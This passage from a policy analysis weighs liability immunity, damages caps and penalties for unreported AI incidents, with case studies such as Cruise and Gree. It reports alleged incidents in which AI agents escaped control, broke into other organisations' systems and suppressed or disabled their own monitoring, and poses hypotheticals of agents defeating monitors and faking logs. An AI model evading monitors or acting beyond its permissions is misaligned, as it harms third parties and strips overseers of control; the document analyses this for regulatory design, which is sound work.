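In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane (2026) explained the company's support for federal testing by saying he favours preventing harm over "relying primarily on accountability afterward". He did not ask for immunity in return. He has a point about catastrophes, since no payment can undo 100 deaths. But the prospect of paying is one reason companies spend money on prevention, so testing and liability work better together.

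Lummis's argument about professionals is probably the best one for immunity. A doctor knows the patient and can reject a model's bad recommendation, while the developer knows neither the patient nor the circumstances. If doctors expected developers to pay for every error, some would check the recommendations less carefully. However, only the developer can repair the model, and one fault may affect thousands of patients whose doctors each see a single odd result. Courts can already divide responsibility between a doctor and a developer according to what each could have done to prevent the harm.

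### The case against

Opponents' first concern is the victims. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Munis that SB 3444 would give developers "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, who also teaches law, said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities can usually be held liable even if they were not reckless. Intent would be especially hard to prove when an AI system carried out the harmful act.

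Recklessness is also a poor description of many AI failures. Haykel gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases, but they failed. A similar error could cost far more without anyone having been reckless.

The largest developers could pay claims at SB 3444's threshold of $1 billion, so immunity could deprive victims of compensation they would otherwise receive. A supporter could fairly reply that victims would get little anyway if a small company faced $50 billion in claims, because the claims would bankrupt it. Even then, victims would share whatever the company had left.

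The next objection is that immunity weakens the incentive to take care where harm is greatest. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a second monitor that halves a 1% chance of an incident costing $1 billion. The monitor prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a liable developer will buy it. An immune developer saves nothing in damages and will buy it only for other reasons, such as its reputation or fear that a court would call the omission reckless. If the incident would cost only $900 million, the developer would be liable under SB 3444 and would have a financial reason to buy the monitor.

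In practice the same monitor might stop both small and large incidents, and liability for the small ones would still encourage the developer to install it. Developers would be more likely to skip precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as a filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons.

Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether protection from lawsuits makes people less careful. American service members generally cannot sue over their treatment in military hospitals, though their families can. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that hospital care for the patients who could not sue cost about 5% less, with no measurable harm to their health. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable hospital complications gradually became more common in states that capped malpractice damages in the early 2000s. Doctors also answer to licensing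 boards and see the patients they injure, so they have reasons for caution that an AI developer may lack. Neither study can settle how developers would behave, but the second is enough reason not to assume that immunity is harmless.

Finally, a developer could qualify for immunity by completing paperwork without making its models safer. Critics describe SB 3444 as unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, and its main conditions concern two documents that the developer writes itself. Supporters can answer that a developer would also have had to follow its published protocol. But a protocol that promises little is easy to follow, and the bill would have encouraged companies to promise less.

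The public seems to share these doubts. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Wired, cited in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). The question, as Wisor described it, did not mention what companies would disclose in return, so the poll probably overstates opposition to exchanging immunity for disclosure.

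### One patient's claim

Suppose an AI agent attacks the networks of several hospitals and disables their medication systems. More than 100 people die or suffer serious injuries. One patient survives with brain damage, and her care, lost wages and suffering are valued at $4 million. The developer's engineers had found in January that the monitor meant to stop such an agent could fail. A repair would have cost $200,000, but a manager postponed it until the next release.

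Without immunity, her lawyers must show four things to win a negligence case:

- The developer owed her a duty of care. It would argue that she was a stranger who had never used its product, and she would reply that it could foresee injuries to patients if its agent attacked a hospital.
- It breached that duty. The $200,000 repair is her best evidence, because it was cheap compared with the danger.
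- The breach caused her injury. The logs must show that a working monitor would have stopped the agent, and the medical records that the failed system injured her.
- She suffered a loss, which she can prove with bills and expert testimony.

If she also shows that the manager knew of a grave danger and consciously ignored it, the jury may add punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the developer.

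Under SB 3444, the developer would produce its safety protocol and transparency report and show that it had followed the protocol until release. The plaintiff would then have to prove that the developer was reckless, because evidence of carelessness would no longer be enough. The manager would testify that the fault had seemed minor and the delay short. The plaintiff might still sue the hospital for poor network security, but if the hospital had taken reasonable care, she would bear the whole loss.

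Immunity could also keep the public from learning what her case would have revealed. If a judge dismissed it before discovery, people outside the company might never hear about the January warning.

### Partial forms of immunity

A legislature can choose a rule between full liability and full immunity. The table compares several options for this patient. It assumes that she has a 60% chance of proving carelessness and a 10% chance of proving recklessness as well, which would add $6 million in punitive damages. These chances are invented, so the table is useful only for comparing the options.

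| Rule | Effect on her claim | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | She recovers $4 million for carelessness and $10 million for recklessness | $3.0 million |
| Immunity unless reckless | She recovers $10 million, but only for recklessness | $1.0 million |
| Bar on punitive damages | She recovers $4 million in either case | $2.4 million |
| Cap of $2 million on all damages | She recovers $2 million in either case | $1.2 million |
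| Rebuttable presumption of care | Her chance of proving carelessness falls to 40% | $2.2 million |
| Affirmative defence | The developer defeats half the claims she would otherwise win, but none involving recklessness | $1.8 million |
| Immunity with a compensation fund | The fund pays 70% of her loss, and she has a 90% chance of proving that the AI system caused it | $2.5 million |

#### A bar on punitive damages

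Protection from punitive damages fits incident reporting best if the law limits it to developers that report promptly. Punitive damages, like a fine set above the harm, can make up for the chance that a developer escapes detection. A developer that reports has given up that chance, so ordinary damages are enough.

The bar on punitive damages would also remove one risk of disclosure, because a report showing what managers knew is the kind of evidence that leads to such awards. Victims could still claim for their whole loss. Developers that stayed silent would still face punitive damages, which would work much like a penalty for failing to report, though an unreliable one because nobody can predict what a jury will award.

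#### A damages cap

A cap on damages per victim lets a developer and its insurers know the most they could owe each person. A $2 million cap would not affect someone with $1 million in losses but would halve the compensation of someone with $4 million in losses, so the worst injured lose the most. If the legislature instead caps the developer's total bill, as the nuclear industry's law does, each victim's share shrinks as the disaster grows. Either kind of cap gives developers a reason to report only if they must report to qualify for it.

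#### A presumption of care

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court would assume that a developer was careful if it followed a recognised standard and reported the incident on time. The patient could rebut the assumption with evidence, such as the postponed repair. This addresses the worry about hindsight without protecting a developer that formally followed the standard but ignored an obvious danger.

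The presumption harms victims more when they have less access to evidence. The patient can rebut it only if she can obtain the January messages and the server logs. A law that combined such a presumption with broad secrecy for a developer's internal records would give the developer nearly full immunity.

#### An affirmative defence

Ohio has offered businesses a defence to some data-breach lawsuits since 2018. To qualify, a company must have and follow a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as those published by NIST. If customers sue because poor security exposed their personal information, the company can defeat their negligence claims by proving that it met these conditions. Customers can still sue for breach of contract.

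The company has to prove that it complied, which helps victims because the company holds the records. Outside bodies write most of the standards, whereas SB 3444 would have let developers rely on protocols they wrote themselves. But proof of compliance is a complete defence, so a customer cannot win by showing that the recognised framework was too weak.

That is a serious problem for frontier AI, where the standards are immature. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control. Courts have long treated following an industry's customs as evidence of care but not as proof of it. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. For now, a presumption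 suits AI better than Ohio's defence because a victim can rebut it by showing that the standard was inadequate.

#### Insurance or a compensation fund

American vaccine law pairs limits on lawsuits with a compensation fund. Under a 1986 act, people who believe a childhood vaccine injured them first apply to a federal programme funded by a tax on each dose. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They may reject the result and sue, though the law bars some claims. The same act requires doctors to report certain injuries after vaccination to officials.

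AI would be harder to cover this way. Officials can list the known side effects of a vaccine, but an AI system might cause almost any kind of harm, and one catastrophe could exhaust the fund. If six developers each paid $20 million a year, they would need more than eight years to collect $1 billion. The government would have to promise to cover any shortfall, or insurers would have to take on part of the risk.

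A fund with a flat levy also gives developers little reason to be careful, because they pay the same whatever their safety record. The law could charge developers more after serious incidents, but the surcharge would have to be much larger for incidents they had hidden, or it would discourage reporting.

A legislature could instead grant limited immunity only to developers that carry substantial insurance. Insurers would want to study incident records before setting a price, and liability policies commonly require companies to report possible claims promptly. An insurer may refuse to pay if the company reports late, which gives the company a strong reason to report but could leave the patient with nothing. The law should therefore make the insurer pay the patient first and then recover the money from the developer that failed to report in time.

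## Penalties for failing to report

A failure-to-report penalty makes silence more expensive, whereas leniency and immunity make reporting less expensive. In the earlier example of an AI agent that does $100 million of damage to a hospital, a developer that cared only about money would report if the penalty exceeded $250 million, or $50 million if the law kept the report out of court. No American state can fine a developer close to either amount for one unreported incident. Two bills in Congress would allow fines that large, but only after the developer had stayed silent for weeks or months.

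### Who pays and how much

| Law or bill | Who can owe a fine | Who enforces it | Maximum for an unreported incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | State attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
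| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Commerce Department, after offering a hearing | $2 million, with each day a separate offence |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | All frontier developers | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, in court | $1 million, with each day a separate violation |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

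California's figure comes from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, New York's from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the EU's from the European Commission's *Article 101*. Illinois will use the same amounts as New York.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section covers only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law has the same gap. Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a frontier model, lose control of it and fail to report the incident, and neither state could fine it under its AI law.

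California's attorney general might be able to address this gap through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets him sue over business practices that break other laws. But the penalty under that law is at most $2,500 per violation, so he would sue mainly to get a court order. The FRONTIER Act removes the gap by making every frontier developer liable for the same daily fine. It also defines large frontier developers partly by their spending, requiring at least $1 billion on AI development over three years as well as revenue of more than $50 million.

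Both states began with much higher penalties. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, one of several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

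Even the original maximum fines would have been too small to make the developer in the hospital example report, but they would have made a difference in smaller cases. If the break-in had done $10 million of damage and every other cost had shrunk in proportion, a fine of just over $5 million would have been enough to make a developer report, provided the report was protected. The original maximums in both states exceeded that amount, and the present ones do not.

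### Flat caps, daily fines and turnover

Suppose a developer does not report the hospital break-in, and a newspaper uncovers it 90 days after the report was due. If the probability of detection is 30%, each rule adds the following amount to the average cost of not reporting.

| Rule | Maximum fine after 90 days | Added to the average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.3 million |
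| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $90 million | $27 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $180 million | $54 million |
| EU AI Act, for Alphabet | About $12.1 billion | About $3.6 billion |

The last row uses the published 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of about $403 billion. This assumes the European Commission would count the whole group's revenue. For a company with revenue below €500 million, 3% comes to less than €15 million, so the fixed amount applies instead.

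A flat penalty cap of $1 million is almost irrelevant to a company as large as Alphabet, which takes in that much revenue about every 78 seconds. The penalty could still matter for a near miss, where the developer owes no damages and a report may cost only a few thousand dollars to prepare. It also matters to companies that would find any court case embarrassing.

A daily fine grows the longer a developer fails to report. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it would pass $50 million after 25 days and $250 million after 125. This suits a reporting duty because each extra day gives the damage longer to spread and leaves other developers exposed to the same fault. But a daily fine starts small. A developer that expects the incident to become public within a week, if at all, risks only $14 million by waiting.

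A ceiling based on turnover is high enough for any company, but it has little to do with the incident. The fine needed to make failing to report unprofitable depends on the harm, the probability of detection and the cost of reporting, none of which rises just because a company earns more from advertising. If Google and an independent developer with $10 billion in revenue hid the same break-in, Google's maximum fine would be $12.1 billion and the developer's would be $300 million. The better argument for using turnover is that it lets a legislature set one ceiling without guessing how large future incidents or companies will be.

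Actual fines are usually far below the legal maximum. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and keep the fine proportionate. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 under the EU's data-protection law was about 1% of its annual revenue, although that law allows up to 4%. American courts would also set fines under the state laws according to the severity of the violation.

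The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that hides one incident might violate SB 53 twice, by failing to report it and by ignoring its own published framework, which must explain how it responds to such incidents. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times. If 80 incidents had each required a report and OpenAI had filed none, the maximum penalty would be $80 million under SB 53. It would be $238 million under New York's rule, provided that "subsequent" violations include those that happened before any court had ruled on the first. Most of the alleged incidents probably fell below both laws' reporting thresholds, so these figures are upper limits.

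### The developer that is already late

Daily fines can discourage a developer that has missed the deadline from ever reporting. Suppose the law keeps reports out of court, so that a timely report of the hospital break-in costs the developer $45 million in total. After 60 days of silence, a new chief executive would like to come forward. Her report would reveal the date of discovery, and the company could owe $120 million for the delay under the AI Incident Reporting Act, bringing its total cost to as much as $165 million. If she waits, there is a 30% chance that the story breaks on day 90 and the company owes $180 million in fines and $100 million to the hospital. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $84 million, which gives her a financial reason to stay silent.

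A discount for late reports would change her decision. If developers that came forward on their own paid a tenth of the accrued fine, reporting on day 60 would cost $57 million, less than staying silent but still more than the $45 million for reporting on time. Like leniency, the discount would have to end once outsiders started asking questions.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow this, because the Commerce Department would have to consider the developer's culpability, its history and any good-faith effort to comply when setting a fine. But a developer cannot rely on a discretionary discount, so the department would need to publish the discount in advance. It could then reserve the full fine for concealment, such as when a manager decides to withhold a report or delete the logs.

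### Cruise: on time but incomplete

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

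The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, required a report within one day of such a crash and an update after ten days. Cruise filed both without mentioning the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when the company met officials the day after the crash. Staff played a video of the crash at several meetings and relied on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody described the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

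The sanctions arrived over 13 months:

- On 24 October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It gave two main reasons, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permit to carry passengers in them.
- In June 2024, the Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
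- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to accept at least two years of closer supervision.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a criminal fine of $500,000, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the agreement.

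The fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing the permits cost Cruise far more. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about 900 employees, roughly a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM cited cost and competition, and the crash alone might have led to a suspension, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from the false reports. Even so, other companies in the industry probably noticed these losses more than the fines.

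Cruise omitted facts from its reports but met its deadlines, so a penalty for lateness would not have applied. SB 53 might not penalise a similar omission by an AI developer, because its reporting form requires little detail and its ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework. If a developer reported that an agent had injured a hospital patient but left out that the agent had disabled its own monitor, the attorney general would have to show either that the omission concealed a catastrophic risk or that the report was too incomplete to count as a report. A duty to include every material fact known at the time would make such an omission a clear violation.

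### Gree: prison for silence

The Chinese manufacturer Gree sold millions of dehumidifiers in the United States, and some overheated and caught fire. American law requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product has a dangerous defect. Prosecutors later proved that two executives at Gree's American sales company, Charley Loh and Simon Chu, knew about the fires by September 2012. The company kept selling the machines and did not report the defect for at least six months. A recall of about 2.2 million dehumidifiers began in September 2013. By late 2016, owners had reported about 450 fires and $19 million in property damage.

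In March 2016, three Gree companies agreed to pay the commission a civil penalty of $15.45 million, a record at the time. The commission had accused them of failing to report, making false statements to its staff and putting a safety-certification mark on machines that did not meet the standard. In 2021 the companies agreed to a $91 million criminal resolution and to compensate fire victims who had not yet been paid. The American sales company pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to report. The Justice Department said it had never before brought a corporate criminal case under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972.

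In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury acquitted Loh and Chu of fraud and conspiracy but convicted them of failing to report the defect. They were the first individuals convicted of this offence, and in 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. The split verdict shows that a separate reporting crime lets prosecutors convict an executive who knowingly withheld a report, even if they cannot persuade a jury that he meant to cheat customers.

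The case also shows how slow this kind of deterrence is, since the executives were sentenced nearly 13 years after they learned of the fires. An AI executive deciding whether to report an escaped agent before next month's product launch may give little weight to a prison sentence that might come a decade later, particularly if prosecutors have brought only one such case in half a century.

### Choices in designing the penalty

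#### Fault

The EU can fine a developer only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The American texts do not set a separate fault requirement for missed reports, but the reporting deadline starts running only when a developer discovers an incident or has enough facts to believe one has occurred, so in practice the penalties apply to companies that knew something about the incident.

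A negligence standard could also cover companies that fail to look for incidents. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them, so a company that reviewed none of its logs might have broken the Act negligently even though it had nothing to report. American law has no equivalent penalty. It would probably be most sensible to apply a negligence standard to failing to find an incident and a strict deadline to reporting one the company has found, because a short first notice takes little work and excuses for missing the deadline are easy to invent.

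#### False statements and good faith

SB 53 bans false statements but exempts those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports after two days that its monitor stopped an agent before the agent reached any patient records. On day five, engineers find a second set of logs showing that the agent had copied 3,000 records. The developer would owe no penalty for the first statement if it had believed the statement and checked the logs that a careful company would check, but a sincere guess would not be exempt.

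Without an exception like this, lawyers would delay every report until they were certain of the facts. But SB 53 makes corrections optional, so the exception should not protect a developer that learns its report was wrong and does not correct it within a few days.

The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives penalises false statements in several documents, including the public report that accompanies a new model and the registration statement that large developers must file. It has no specific rule on false incident reports, which would fall under the general federal crime of lying to the government, and that crime requires proof of intent. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no section on false statements, but it lets the Commerce Department inspect records, take testimony under oath and order a developer to hand over material it left out. Those powers would have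 been useful with Cruise, whose reports omitted a fact visible in its own video.

The European Commission may fine a company up to the same 3% ceiling if it negligently supplies incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

#### Executives

None of the five texts punishes an executive for hiding an incident. The FRONTIER Act contains prison terms of up to ten years, but only for people who wilfully break an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model. The bill sets no penalty for an executive who conceals the incident that would have led to such an order, although other criminal laws might apply if the executive lied to investigators or destroyed evidence.

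Personal liability would punish the person who decides to stay silent, who rarely pays the fine. But engineers who fear prosecution may stop writing down what they see, and companies may arrange for a junior employee to take the blame. A law could limit both dangers by making one named senior officer responsible for reports and punishing only those who knowingly withhold or falsify a report. Engineers would fulfil their duty by passing their findings to that officer. The officer would then have a personal reason to ask for the findings in writing, as proof of what she had and had not known.

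#### Sanctions other than fines

Cruise needed a permit to operate, so the state could stop its business within a day. American AI developers need no comparable permit. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before operating there, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and New York cannot withdraw it to punish a company for hiding an incident. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. The FRONTIER Act has a similar registration rule, with a fine of $10,000 a day.

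Emergency orders are a poor substitute for reporting penalties, because the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary of Commerce to issue them only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not issue one against a company that hid a past incident but had since repaired the fault. The fine for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day.

Courts and regulators have other options between a fine and a shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply, and a developer that disobeyed would risk being held in contempt. A regulator could require a company that had concealed an incident to pay for an independent review of all its logs for two years, which would also raise the chance of finding other hidden incidents. At almost no cost to the government, it could also publish the names of companies that concealed incidents while keeping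 timely reports confidential. In the earlier example, bad publicity cost the developer $50 million, more than any American state could fine it.

### When high fines produce too many reports

A developer that fears a large fine may report everything. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) analysed this problem in banking. A bank privately judges how likely each transaction is to be money laundering and decides whether to report it. The government has limited staff and uses the reports to choose what to investigate. If an unreported transaction turns out to be criminal, the bank pays a fine. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that it finds less and less suspicious. At the extreme, it reports every transaction, and the government knows no more about where to look than if it had received no reports.

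The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a developer's monitors flag three groups of events in a year:

- 10 events, each with a 50% chance of being serious
- 100 events, each with a 5% chance
- 5,000 events, each with a 0.1% chance

Each group contains five serious events on average. Filing a report costs the developer $50,000, and an unreported serious event has a 30% chance of being discovered. The developer reports an event if the expected fine for not reporting it is more than $50,000. If the fine is $10 million, for example, the expected fine for not reporting an event in the second group is 5% × 30% × $10 million, or $150,000, so the developer reports it. The regulator can investigate 100 reports a year and cannot tell from the reports which events are the most serious.

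| Fine for hiding a serious event | Reports filed | Serious events among them | Serious events that the regulator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| $10 million | 110 | 10 | About 9 |
| $180 million | 5,110 | 15 | About 0.3 |

The middle fine works best. The lowest leaves most of the serious events unreported, and the highest buries them among trivial ones. The numbers are invented, but Takáts found that American experience fitted the theory. As fines on banks rose, banks filed many more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things changed in those years, including the government's attention to terrorism, so this evidence is only suggestive.

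Takáts proposed lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, with a fee of $100,000, the developer would not report the 5,000 least suspicious events even if the fine were $180 million, but would still report the other 110. A fee would be awkward for AI, though, because it would also discourage reports of near misses, which developers have the least legal incentive to report. Lower fines would create a similar problem, because a large fine is necessary in the hospital example.

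The solution is to keep high fines for clear cases and lower the risk of a penalty in doubtful ones. A law could protect a developer that wrote down at the time why it considered an event too minor to report, if that judgement was reasonable. Auditors could later check a sample of these notes. Developers could also report the least serious events as a monthly count and rank their individual reports by urgency, and the law could penalise any developer that deliberately hid a grave incident among the minor ones. Takáts's problem arises because a report contains too little information about how suspicious the bank was, and a ranking would supply some of that information. Regulators could use AI models to help sort the reports, but only if developers included enough detail to tell them apart.

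The number of reports a law produces depends as much on how broadly it defines what must be reported as on the size of its fines. The AI Incident Reporting Act would be especially likely to produce too many reports, because it combines fines of $2 million a day with a requirement to report deceptive model behaviour, however minor. SB 53 errs in the other direction, with low fines and a narrow reporting requirement, so the state is unlikely to receive too many reports.

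### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no government seems to have fined an AI developer for failing to report an incident. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect in January. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August.

In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a court agreed, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, the same as for hiding a critical safety incident.

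In late September, as part of California's ongoing investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company said it looked forward to providing information and had notified the organisations affected.

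Bonta sued in November, but the heading of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If that is true, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until then, which helps explain why a reporting law would have been a weak basis for the case. The state instead treats the late discovery as evidence of poor monitoring and alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier warning signs.

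Bonta also wants remedies beyond SB 53's fines. He has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, either order could matter far more than a $1 million fine.

The lawsuit may also affect how much developers disclose. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, which would be a good reason to seek penalties. But the Associated Press noted that the complaint also uses information OpenAI had published itself. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published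 research that found more capable models were harder to supervise. Using such statements in court is legitimate, but other developers will notice that OpenAI's disclosures supplied evidence against it, while SB 53's penalties gave them little reason to fear staying silent.

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. It planned to open formal proceedings as early as December but might wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, although the AI Act exempts some research.

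Failure to report is unlikely to be the main charge against OpenAI or Anthropic. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials said in July that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew. Article 101 does not promise a smaller fine to a company that reports its own failure, though the Commission must take account of commitments in the EU's codes of practice. If the Commission fines either company for the underlying failure, the size of any reduction for early notice will show other developers how much prompt reporting can lower a fine.

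## How unreported events come to light

A penalty for failing to report an event deters a developer only if someone else might expose it. That could be an employee, an evaluator working inside the company, an auditor, a victim, an outside researcher or a government inspector. If two of them act independently, with chances a and b of exposing the event, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The developer in the hospital example faced a 30% chance of discovery. An employee who adds a separate 30% chance raises the total to 51%, which cuts the fine needed to induce a report from $250 million to about $106 million if the report is unprotected, while no fine is needed if the law keeps the report out of court.

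These routes overlap, so one problem can make several of them fail. If an agent has faked its logs, for example, an auditor, an evaluator and an inspector might all miss the same break-in.

### Employees

Employees can know about decisions that no log records, such as a manager's choice not to file a report. They may also notice risks before an incident occurs. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the company's agents went rogue, and that the executives ignored them.

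The whistleblower section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence her, for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows one of two things:

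- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. That law would protect a sales engineer who told the state that his company had missed the 15-day reporting deadline, but not one who reported a danger that broke no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that nobody yet knows exactly who counts as covered. The term could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who manage catastrophic risks.

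The narrow trigger for company reports also limits what employees can safely disclose. If an agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's billing system without hurting anyone, the developer does not break the law by staying silent. To be protected, a covered employee who told the attorney general would have to show that she reasonably feared a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. As LawAI points out, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to one person. Otherwise, her best argument would be that the escape showed the company had broken its own published safety framework, which SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from doing.

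#### The internal channel and the burden of proof

Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and every quarter it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. A disclosure through this channel makes it hard for the company to claim later that it had not discovered an incident. But the directors might not hear of the incident until long after the 15-day reporting deadline.

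An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If her worry was sincere but poorly supported and the company found out who she was, she might have no claim under the section. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice or writing to them every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomed this rule but criticised the law overall.

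If the company dismisses her and she sues, she must first show that her disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If she went to the attorney general in March and lost her job in a round of layoffs in May, the company would need something like a layoff list from February with her name on it. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. The court can also award her legal fees if she wins. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to LawAI, so her lawsuit has to provide most of the deterrence.

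#### Contractors and outside groups

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although frontier developers often use them for safety evaluations and for attacking models to find weaknesses. A contractor who reports that an agent broke out of a test may therefore lose the next contract and have no legal claim. Some contractors who work full time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees.

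The EU's Code of Practice is broader. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against anyone who learned of a systemic risk through work for the company and told the authorities, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection, and the EU's AI Office takes reports through an online tool. In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act has no whistleblower clause, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office mentions none.

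SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers who disclose information to a private organisation. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies, but it did not disclose what the information was, so outsiders cannot judge whether the three were whistleblowers. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. The dismissals have probably made other employees more cautious.

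Employees can expose only what they know. If a break-in appears in logs that nobody has read, no employee can report it.

### Evaluators inside companies

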